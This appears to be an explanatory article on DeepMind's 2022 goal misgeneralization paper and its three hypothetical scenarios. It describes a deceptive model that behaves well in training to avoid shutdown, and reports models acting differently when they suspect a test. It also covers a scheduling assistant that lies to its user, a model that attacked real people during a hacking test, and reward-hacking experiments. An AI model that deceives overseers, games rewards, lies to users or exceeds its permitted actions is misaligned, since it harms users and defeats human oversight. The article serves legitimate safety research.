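# The three hypothetical AI scenarios in DeepMind's 2022 goal misgeneralization paper

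## How a system can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, an agent trained to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. The reward was correct, but during training an agent that simply headed right would have earned the same reward as one that headed for the coin.

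Later that year, Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and five colleagues at the AI company DeepMind gave the failure a broader definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), posted to the preprint server arXiv on 4 October and revised on 2 November. Much of the paper concerns real systems, and Section 3 presents five examples, from small grid games to large language models. Section 4 then describes three hypothetical scenarios, before the paper turns to proposed remedies. The first involves two AI systems that behave alike in training, the second a scheduling assistant that lies to its user, and the third a coding system that turns to hacking. None of these scenarios was run as an experiment, so any support for them comes from the definition and evidence earlier in the paper.

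### The definition

The paper describes training as a search through a family of functions. Each function f_θ turns inputs into outputs (in a game, what the agent has observed into its next move), and θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. A scoring function s rates each candidate on the training data, D_train. The system can learn the wrong goal when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on D_train but behave differently on D_test, the situations the system meets later. The score then gives no reason to prefer one setting to the other. The choice depends on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A difference between the training situations and later ones, called a distribution shift, raises the risk.

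Inductive bias is hard to predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in a maze, then let them choose between other objects. Shape tended to affect their choices more than colour did, although the reward did not favour shape. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier maze experiment, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

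All this applies to any failure to generalize, including gibberish. Shah and colleagues reserve the name goal misgeneralization for cases that meet three conditions in the test setting:

- The system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

A system is capable of a task in a given setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording a prompt or training the system a little more on a small amount of data. Shah and colleagues call this definition of capability provisional. Behaviour fits a goal if the system already does the task well without tuning, and several goals can fit at once. In CoinRun, the agent's behaviour in training fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", so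 both are training goals, but only the second is a test goal.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning (training by reward). Their definition applies when an agent earns little reward but its behavior looks more like that of something maximizing a reward than like an arbitrary routine. Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning but require that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, they class the failure as one of capability.

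Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization draws on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one may describe a thing as having goals whenever that description predicts what it does. They state explicitly that the system need not have an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one. This makes the definition easy to apply without looking inside the system, but also permissive, since whatever a system does, some task consists of doing exactly that. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues therefore require a non-trivial task on which the system comes close to the best possible score.

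Brown and Young offer better evidence that describing agents as having goals can help predict their behavior. For each of 108 agents, they gave every object a single score, fitted to some of the agent's choices. They then used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often, and were right for about 90% of the pairs they had not used for fitting. Agents without stable preferences would not be that predictable. However, these agents act in 8-by-8 mazes, and a stable preference for crosses over rings is much simpler than a plan.

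### A flight-booking assistant

An appendix to the paper gives an example without deep learning that is small enough to work through by hand. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice, by weighing three features: cost, number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3], so all three count against a flight. The assistant instead learns [1, −5, 2], which Shah and colleagues chose to fit the training data as well as Alice's own weights do. Under the learned weights, a high price and a night departure count in a flight's favour.

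The flights in the following table are invented and do not come from the paper. Cost is in hundreds of dollars, and the assistant books the flight with the higher total.

| Choice | Totals with Alice's weights | Totals with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training: $400 direct by day, or $200 with one stop by day | −4 and −7 | 4 and −3 |
| Training: $300 direct by night, or $300 with one stop by day | −6 and −8 | 5 and −2 |
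| Training: $500 with one stop by day, or $200 with two stops by night | −10 and −15 | 0 and −6 |
| Test: $200 direct by day, or $600 direct by night | −2 and −9 | 2 and 8 |

In all three training choices, both sets of weights favour the first flight. In the test choice, Alice would take the $200 day flight, but the assistant books the $600 night flight.

The flight Alice picks differs from the one she turns down by Δc in cost, Δs in stops and Δn in night flying. Her weights favour her pick when −Δc − 5Δs − 3Δn > 0, and the learned weights favour it when Δc − 5Δs + 2Δn > 0. Adding the two inequalities cancels cost and leaves −10Δs − Δn > 0. Both sets of weights can therefore favour her pick only when it has fewer stops, or when it has the same number of stops and leaves by day while the alternative leaves by night. If the training data contain only such choices, they cannot include a choice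 between two flights that differ only in price. Alice's feedback was always accurate, but she never faced a choice that showed how she felt about paying more.

The assistant also meets the capability condition. It needs no new mechanism to use the right weights, and one choice like the last row of the table would rule out the weights it learned. Its behaviour fits a different goal, something like "book expensive night flights with few stops". Shah and colleagues commit themselves to little when they use the word "goal", and few people would say that three numbers amount to a wish for expensive flights.

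However, one revealing choice may not be enough if the score is an average. Suppose that one training choice in a hundred depended on price alone. An assistant with the wrong weights could still agree with Alice 99% of the time, and a training method that accepts a nearly perfect score might stop there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows formally that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximizes average reward. In theory, training can rule it out by instead minimizing regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in the situation where regret is largest. Existing methods that take this approach did better in grid-world tests, but they did not always find the solution the theory requires.

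### Flawed rewards and plain breakdowns

Specification gaming is a better-known way for an AI system to end up with the wrong goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare this to a student who copies homework to get a good mark. The marking scheme rewards the copying, and a better scheme would stop it. Alice, by contrast, would never have approved the $600 night flight. Her assistant needs training choices for which the two sets of weights give different answers, and better feedback on the old choices would not help.

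Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps the same distinction. It attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, which several goals satisfy on the training data. The distinction is clear in a toy example but often unclear in a system that learned from many people's judgements.

Shah and colleagues used an agent built by another DeepMind team to distinguish goal misgeneralization from simple malfunction. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that is hidden from it and changes each episode. It gets +1 for the correct next sphere, −1 for an incorrect one, and always +1 for the first sphere of the episode (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*). With five spheres, a random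 guess at the order is right one time in twelve. In training, a scripted expert that has the correct order accompanies the agent part of the time. The agent learns to follow the expert and to repeat the route after the expert leaves.

Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, avoiding obstacles but incurring one penalty after another, even though its past rewards are among its inputs. Ideally it would have stopped following its partner after the first penalty and started exploring. In a separate test, they flipped the agent's view vertically, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Both are failures to generalize, but only the behaviour with the anti-expert fits a goal, which is to follow the partner.

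Bhoopchand and colleagues call this kind of result "unsurprising", since the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. Following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order had led to the same behavior, much as stops had determined all of Alice's choices.

The capability condition fits this case less well than the flight example. The agent can still navigate, but to do well with a bad guide it would have to work out the order alone, and Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it cannot solve the task when no bot is present. Agents in a simpler world did learn to find the order by trial and error after they had learned to follow, so perhaps a little tuning would be enough. But according to the team's earlier preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), agents stopped reaching that stage when the training tasks grew steadily harder,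 as they did for the final agent. The anti-expert runs are good evidence that a system can competently pursue an unintended goal after correct feedback, but weaker evidence that this particular system could have done what its designers wanted.

They also leave open how often such failures arise. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) point out that they did not design this example. Other examples took more effort. In a companion post, *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the researchers say they adjusted one grid game "quite a bit" before it gave a clean result. They also tried to get a language model to invent facts when it summarized essays, because they thought it might have learned to value stating facts for its own sake. It sometimes did invent them, but its behaviour looked merely weird, and they left the example out of the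 paper.

### Why competence makes it worse

Shah and colleagues went on to imagine more powerful systems because of the scores in the sphere game. An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually finishes with a reward of 0 or 1, because the first sphere visited always gives a reward. An agent that follows the anti-expert can score much lower. Under the game's rules, visiting twenty spheres in a consistently wrong order brings one reward and nineteen penalties, a total of −18. The more skilfully the agent keeps up with the anti-expert, the faster it loses points. The paper's companion website, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, describes the result as "far worse than a random policy".

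Langosco and colleagues write that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas a failure of capability risks only accidents. This understates the danger of accidents, which can be very serious if the system is in charge of something dangerous. Still, greater ability tends to make accidents rarer, whereas it helps a system with a wrong goal get further with that goal, including against people who try to stop it. Shah and colleagues develop that possibility in their three scenarios.

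## Two systems that behave alike in training: the intended and the deceptive model

The first scenario takes up only a few lines of *Goal Misgeneralization* and involves no particular task. Shah and colleagues compare two imaginary AI systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. The intended model, A1, performs its task as its designers meant it to. The deceptive model, A2, pursues some undesired goal, but it knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, and that it would then fail to achieve that goal. The argument has four steps:

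1. A2 behaves well during training to avoid shutdown, so it does exactly what A1 does.
2. A scoring function that depends only on behaviour gives both systems the same score, even if the function is flawless.
3. Training could therefore produce either system, and the designers would not know which one they had.
4. If they had A2, it would be plotting to subvert human oversight in order to pursue its own goal, possibly with catastrophic results.

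The second step follows from the first. The others depend on how easily training would produce a system like A2 and whether such a system could keep up the deception.

### Same behaviour, unknown odds

Let D stand for everything the designers observe during training. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that they have A2 rather than A1:

P(A2 | D) / P(A1 | D) = [P(D | A2) / P(D | A1)] × [P(A2) / P(A1)]

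The first fraction on the right compares how likely the observed behaviour is under each system. Because the two systems behave identically, it equals 1, and the odds do not change. If the training method was a thousand times more likely to produce A1 than A2, A1 is still a thousand times more likely after we observe the behaviour. If the method favoured A2, no amount of good behaviour in training changes that either.

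The designers therefore do not know which system they have, but that does not make the two equally likely. Shah and colleagues write that inductive biases "will typically make one of these much more likely in practice", and that thinking in terms of goal misgeneralization does not reveal which one. The scenario shows that a deceptive model is possible without estimating how likely it is.

The same equation explains why A2 is harder to deal with than the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun. In CoinRun, designers can put coins in different places during training so that the two candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried this and found that it prevented the failure. More varied training does not help with A2 as long as the system recognises that people would notice bad behaviour in each new situation, because it then behaves well there too.

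For this reason, Shah and colleagues discuss remedies for deception separately. A2 must in some sense know that its designers would object to what it is doing, or it would have no reason to deceive them. Tools that examine a model's internal computation might detect that knowledge, as might other AI models that help people evaluate it. Designers could then penalise deception that the system's outputs do not reveal. Shah and colleagues warn, however, that selecting against deception in this way may instead produce a model that also deceives the tools.

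### Where A2's goal would come from

Shah and colleagues explicitly mark A2's knowledge of the threat of shutdown as an assumption. A2's undesired goal is also an assumption, and the scenario doesn't explain how training produced either. This gap matters because A2 differs from the paper's real examples. In CoinRun, training directly strengthened the habit that later caused the trouble, whereas A2 is rewarded only for the good behaviour it adopts as a means to its goal.

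Suppose the flight-booking assistant secretly wanted to fill one airline's planes, and booked the flights Alice preferred only because she would otherwise replace it. Nothing in her feedback would have encouraged this preference. If the assistant developed it before understanding that Alice could replace it, it would book the airline's flights, she would object, and training would weaken the preference. The assistant would also have to care about bookings far in the future, or it would gain nothing by waiting. Each time, it would have to work out that pleasing Alice served its purpose, whereas an assistant like A1 would just book the flight she wanted. A training method that favours simpler or shorter computations would therefore favour A1.

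None of this rules out A2. A system might pick up odd goals from its training text, or acquire a goal that rarely affects its behaviour until it is capable enough to plan. But these are further claims about training that the scenario does not include.

A2 also fits awkwardly with the paper's definition of a goal, which depends only on behaviour. During training, A1 and A2 behave identically, so they have the same goals by that definition, and only something internal can distinguish them.

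This is nevertheless the only one of the three scenarios that DeepMind repeated in its blog post about the paper on 7 October 2022. In the post, Shah and colleagues describe A1 and A2 as two possible types of artificial general intelligence, and A2 knows that it will be "penalised", rather than shut down, if it defies its designers' intentions. The paper's wording is better because a system that no longer runs cannot achieve its goal, so the threat of shutdown explains why A2 behaves. A penalty in training gives A2 a reason to behave only if it cares about the penalty itself or understands that training would then alter its goal.

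### Counting the possible schemers

Almost any long-term goal would give a system the same reason to behave well that A2 has, and some researchers have used a counting argument to take this as a sign that deceptive systems are likely. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument, which is that someone drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys should expect an X unless they have a strong reason to expect a Y.

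The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined the version of this argument about deception in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer performs well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that schemers can have a wide variety of goals, while far fewer goals would make a system behave well without scheming. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict form of the argument, in which the possible goals are equally likely, from a "hazy" one, which he relies on. In the hazy form, the premise is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves significant weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

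The strict version fails because the odds of getting a schemer depend on both the number of scheming goals and how likely training is to arrive at each one, which is the inductive bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a million scheming goals for every harmless one, but that training is ten million times less likely to arrive at any particular scheming goal than at any particular harmless one. The odds are then ten to one against a schemer.

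Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize at all. Suppose that a network has to sort 1,000 pictures into cats and dogs and is given the correct labels for 900 of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label the other 100, and only one is entirely correct. Someone who treated them all as equally likely would expect the network to get about 50 right. In practice, networks often do far better, because training strongly favours some solutions over others, which the count ignores.

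This is a good objection to the strict argument, but it does not show that training favours A1 over A2. The hundred remaining pictures resemble the ones the network learned from, so A2 would label them just as well as A1. Similarly, an agent that always heads right in CoinRun does well on new levels as long as the coin is still at the right-hand end. Both A1 and A2 would succeed on familiar kinds of cases, so success on those cases is not evidence against either.

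A weak form of the hazy argument still holds. It gives a reason to look for deceptive systems but hardly any basis for estimating how likely they are. Carlsmith responded to the essay warmly. He welcomed more work to clarify, and perhaps debunk, the theoretical arguments, and repeated that he regards experiments as the most promising source of evidence about scheming.

### A consensus among DeepMind's safety researchers

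In November 2022, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed published accounts of how misaligned AI might cause an existential catastrophe, looking for one that they all found plausible. They settled on an account in which specification gaming and goal misgeneralization together produce a system that plans towards an unintended goal, seeks power as a means to it and deceives the people in charge. The team asked which route was most likely if such a catastrophe happened, and did not assess how likely the catastrophe was.

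The paper's definitions allow for A2. Feedback counts as good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated system would choose, whatever the actual system's reasons. Rewarding A2 for such an output therefore counts as good feedback even if A2 chose it to hide its intentions. The standard is also so strict that few real training runs could meet it, since one bad judgement among a huge number of training examples is enough to make a failure count as specification gaming.

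One critic objected in the comments that the story made unnecessary assumptions. When training rewards answers that people rate highly, a system can get higher ratings by misleading its raters, so training already selects for deceptive behaviour, even in a system with no long-term plan or desire for power. The critic thought this story was more probable because it made fewer assumptions. The critic added that people often mislead others by first misleading themselves, and that a system trained into similar habits might have no deceptive thoughts for researchers to find.

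One team member, speaking personally, disagreed and guessed at odds of about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception. This person argued that if people could still switch off a system with a harmful goal, and the system never considered deceiving anyone, it would choose plans that openly asked people for help, and they would stop it. Systems capable of thinking about deception should also arrive well before systems so powerful that they could ignore people. The team member added that assuming explicit deception is useful because researchers can then look for the system's knowledge that its designers would object.

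The first part of this reply is persuasive if people would notice and intervene. The critic imagined a different situation, in which companies hand over so much of the economy to AI systems that nobody can easily stop them, and the systems that mislead people are also the most profitable. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people would still have effective control when things went wrong. The critic also attributes the failure to the feedback, so it would not be goal misgeneralization.

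The 20 to 1 figure is the ratio of the probabilities of two kinds of catastrophe, so both could still be very unlikely. If catastrophe with explicit deception had a probability of 2%, for example, catastrophe without it would have a probability of 0.1%.

Victoria Krakovna, who worked on both the paper and the review, later said that she still endorsed the consensus account but was uncertain about its deceptive part, because she doubted whether large language models would become goal-directed enough for deception. Goal-directedness is the least supported assumption about A2. A language model can know a great deal about training and oversight without having a stable goal that it would use this knowledge to pursue.

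Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, uses "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It proposes two lines of defence. Better oversight and training should make a misaligned model less likely, and monitoring and access controls should limit the damage if a model is misaligned anyway. The second line makes sense only if a model that behaves well in training can still be misaligned, which the A1/A2 example was meant to show.

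### Models that suspect a test

A2 can behave well whenever it matters only if it recognises when people are watching. In 2022 this was a supposition about future systems, but by late 2026 models often considered whether they were being watched. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a summary by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

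These findings make the first step of the argument more believable, since a system must recognise tests to save its good behaviour for them. But they are very weak evidence about whether a model has a hidden goal. A1 has the same knowledge as A2 and would detect the same clues, such as an implausible company name or a password left in an obvious place. Both systems would produce something like the 96%, so the figure barely changes the odds between them.

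A change in behaviour would be more informative. Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act differently when they suspect a test. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have influenced a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

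Other researchers have compared behaviour directly, with conflicting results. The result closest to A2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post that its author calls very tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 received a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

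A2 would behave better when it learned of a test, as Fable 5.2 did. However, a competent A2 would not have fallen for such an obvious trap in a third of the other runs. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, which a model with no hidden goal could follow.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports the opposite pattern. Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Many of the failures may therefore have happened because the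 models guessed wrongly what was being tested. Worse behaviour in evaluations is not what one would expect from a system that saves its best behaviour for tests, although A2 would also behave well in ordinary use while it waited for a rare opportunity.

A security incident at AISI in July 2026 fits A2 even less well. During a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A2 would behave well if it thought it was in a test, whereas Mythos 5 used that belief to justify an attack. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Such behaviour is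 dangerous, but a system with a secret plan would have avoided drawing attention to itself.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were trained better or because they knew they were being evaluated. This is a practical version of the A1/A2 problem, because both explanations fit the good behaviour and observing more of it will not show which is correct.

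In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about, a possibility close to A2. Three of the four supporting arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the processes used for the current models. These three concern the starting odds in Bayes' rule, where any case against A2 has to begin. The fourth relies on Anthropic's assessment of the models themselves, and a system like A2 could undermine any part of that assessment based on behaviour. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

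## The scheduling assistant that lies to Alice

The deceptive model scenario requires a hidden goal but doesn't explain where it comes from. In the second scenario, the AI learns the wrong goal in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* grants that the deceptive model may seem "particularly exotic" and turns to a more ordinary system, an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice tended to meet her friends in restaurants, so she was pleased when the assistant booked them.

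Three short dialogues show what could happen. Before the pandemic, Alice says she would like to catch up with Bob, the assistant suggests a table at a Thai restaurant the next day, and she accepts. During the pandemic, she makes the same request. An assistant with the intended goal asks whether she wants to meet in person or online, then arranges the video call she asks for. An assistant with the wrong goal suggests the restaurant again. When Alice refuses and asks for a video call, it reminds her how much she has missed the curry there. She says she would rather not get sick, and it tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID. Alice believes this and agrees to go.

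In the table below, a booking scores 1 if Alice gets the kind of meeting she prefers and 0 if she does not.

| Situation | What Alice prefers | Score for "book restaurants" | Score for "book what Alice prefers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | Restaurant | 1 | 1 |
| During the pandemic | Video call | 0 | 1 |

The training data come only from the first row, where the two goals earn the same score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and shows that training in it may produce goal misgeneralization. The absence of a pandemic separates the two rows. It is a fixed feature, a fact about the world that never varied during training.

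An assistant that had never heard of the pandemic would also suggest the restaurant, but Alice could correct it in one sentence. Shah and colleagues rule out ignorance by assuming that their assistant would keep booking restaurants even if it knew she preferred video calls, which she tells it in the dialogue. If it can also set up a video call, the case meets all three conditions in the paper's definition.

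The scenario does not explain how an assistant trained before the pandemic knows about COVID vaccines. The assistant might look things up without any change to its goal. But if it is still learning from Alice's feedback, each time she refuses a restaurant she gives it a new training example against booking one. Lying would interfere with that correction, because Alice would approve a booking she would have rejected if she had known the facts. From then on her feedback would be wrong, and any failure that feedback caused would be specification gaming by the paper's definitions.

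### From a wrong booking to a lie

A habit of booking restaurants explains the assistant's first suggestion and might lead it to book a table when Alice asked for a video call, but it would give the assistant no reason to bring up the curry. To persuade her, the assistant has to treat the restaurant meeting as a goal, recognise her refusal as an obstacle and predict what would change her mind. To lie, it must also value honesty less than the booking, or not at all. From the dialogue alone, the assistant could be honestly mistaken about vaccines, but Shah and colleagues call its claim a lie, so it must know the claim is false.

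The paper's definition of a goal provides none of this. Behaviour fits the goal "schedule Alice's meetings in restaurants" if the meetings end up in restaurants, whether the system gets there by reflex or by planning. At least in the training dialogue the paper gives, Alice accepts the first suggestion, so training neither taught the assistant to persuade her nor penalised it for lying to get past a refusal. Her refusal is as new to the assistant as the pandemic, so its response depends on what it learned elsewhere.

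A language model could have learned from its training text how people persuade and deceive each other. Developers usually also train assistants to be truthful, so the scheduler would lie only if that training failed too, which could happen. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, one of the models discussed in *Goal Misgeneralization*, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first. A scheduler trained that way might learn to put a successful booking ahead of honesty. The lie would then come partly from flawed instructions to the raters, which would make the scenario a less pure case of goal misgeneralization.

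*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) provides experimental evidence for the part of the story in which a system has the right answer and does not act on it. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar trained small language models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward always went to the correct answer, but a model could earn it by choosing A without doing any maths. On a test with the options shuffled, this training cut Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and raised the share of questions on which it chose A from 26% to 94%. The effect was mostly absent in the larger Qwen2.5 models, including one about the same size as the Llama model, so size alone does not explain the difference.

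Some models still solved the problem before giving the wrong option. For Qwen2.5-3B, a second language model judged that this happened on 66% of questions, while a simpler check for the correct number in the reasoning found it on 19%. In one example, the model explicitly rejects A in its reasoning and then chooses it.

Alice's assistant would have argued for option A, whereas these models' reasoning did nothing to support the wrong answer. The reward depended only on the format and the chosen option, so training did not encourage such arguments. The same pattern appeared when Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It picked the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. This is strong evidence that correct rewards can teach a language model a bad habit, but that kind of habit would only get Alice the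 wrong booking.

### Shields, trees and the objection about weak agents

The paper's experiment closest to the pandemic story is a small game called Monster Gridworld. An agent on a 14-by-14 grid gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent disappears and uses up the shield. It makes sense to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

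Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present, and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. They tested all of them for 200 steps. They ran the training ten times for each length, dropped the best and worst runs, and averaged the other eight. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and they ate fewer apples than the agents trained on 200. Those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The failure was partial, since the 25-step agents still ate some apples and did not pursue shields at every opportunity.

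When the team discussed the paper on an online forum, one commenter objected that the examples showed weak capabilities rather than wrong goals. In one game, the monsters vanished and the agent had no way to adapt. In a second, an agent that never stops learning earns points by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. As its skill improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the game, earned almost nothing for a long time, and then learned to leave enough standing. This example didn't impress the commenter either, who thought that making the mistake only once was rather good for such a simple learner.

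Learning from one mistake is enough only if the mistake can be undone. In another version of the game, where trees never returned once they were all gone, the agent still destroyed them and could not recover. Alice's assistant could learn from her illness only after she had caught COVID. The objection is stronger as a point about what the agents understood. They could collect apples well, but the experiment does not show that they could recognise when shields had become useless. This objection does not apply to Alice's assistant, because Shah and colleagues assume that it understands what she wants.

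Another commenter concluded that systems competently pursue a wrong goal in strange circumstances, not by default. One of the paper's authors accepted this for the systems of 2022 but not for future ones, which would be more general and more competent. The author added that language models in strange situations stayed competent in some respects but behaved too oddly for the team to attribute any simple goal to them, as in its abandoned attempt with essay summaries. The maths experiment has since produced language models that follow a very simple wrong rule but keep much of their ability. In the Qwen family, however, the more capable models avoided the rule, which is some evidence against the author's prediction.

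### Would more varied training have helped?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the CoinRun agent to illustrate goal misgeneralization, although that failure turned out to be easy to prevent. Shah and colleagues trained new agents with the coin placed at random in the last 20% of each level, and these agents then found coins anywhere in the level. The original agent had earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

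Alice's assistant might not need to see a pandemic in training if it saw enough occasions when she preferred a phone call or a walk in the park, since any of these would distinguish "book restaurants" from "book what Alice prefers". The paper's concern that designers cannot vary every feature that stays fixed in training is therefore less serious when ordinary situations already distinguish the two goals. It is still serious if the assistant learns only a more complicated habit from those situations, such as booking a restaurant unless it is sunny.

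*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used three kinds of maze to test how common such occasions must be in training for a system to learn the right goal. In one, a mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a maze with keys and chests, but about 1% in one where the cheese usually lay on a dish. These results don't establish the threshold for a scheduling assistant. But if it were 10%, Alice could still end up with the wrong assistant if she skipped the restaurant 5% of the time.

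The regret-based methods did better in the corner maze, where all of them worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. With keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the available reward incorrectly. The study also assumes that designers can train on situations that distinguish the goals and correctly reward behavior in them. For Alice's assistant, someone would have to think of occasions when a restaurant would disappoint her and know what she would want instead.

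Retraining the assistant after the pandemic begins may not fully remove the old goal. Brown and Young trained most of their maze agents to reach one object and then another. After the second stage, the agents were still drawn to features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. Each agent had only one training run, but the pattern appeared across many pairs of objects. Mishra and colleagues found something similar when they gave their biased models 200 more training steps with the options shuffled. Some models recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on a 50-question test of other subjects. An assistant could therefore book video calls correctly after retraining but still favour restaurants in situations the new data did not cover.

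### Asking Alice

*Goal Misgeneralization* also suggests keeping all the solutions that fit the training data and deferring to people when those solutions lead to different actions. Before the pandemic, the assistant would choose the Thai restaurant whether its goal was "book restaurants" or "book what Alice prefers". Once the two goals lead to different choices, the assistant asks Alice, as it does in the intended dialogue.

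It is hard to decide how much the possible goals must conflict before the assistant should ask Alice a question. Her history also fits "book Thai food" and "book late-morning meetings", so an assistant that acted only when an action fit every possible goal would question her about almost everything. It could instead weight each goal by how plausible it seemed at the start. But if "book restaurants" began with 90% of the weight, the assistant might book the table without asking.

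Asking Alice what she wants also helps only if the assistant acts on her answer, whichever goal it favours. In the third dialogue, she says what she wants without being asked, and the assistant talks her out of it.

A system can even learn to ask unnecessary questions. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which a computer evaluated an expression with two unknown letters, asking for both values before it gave the answer. When the researchers asked Gopher for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Asking at least one question had been right in all ten examples, just as booking a restaurant had been right for Alice.

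### Other fixed features and cascading failures

Training data always contain many fixed features. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war, cheap clean water in developed countries and the fact that quantum computers have not replaced classical ones.

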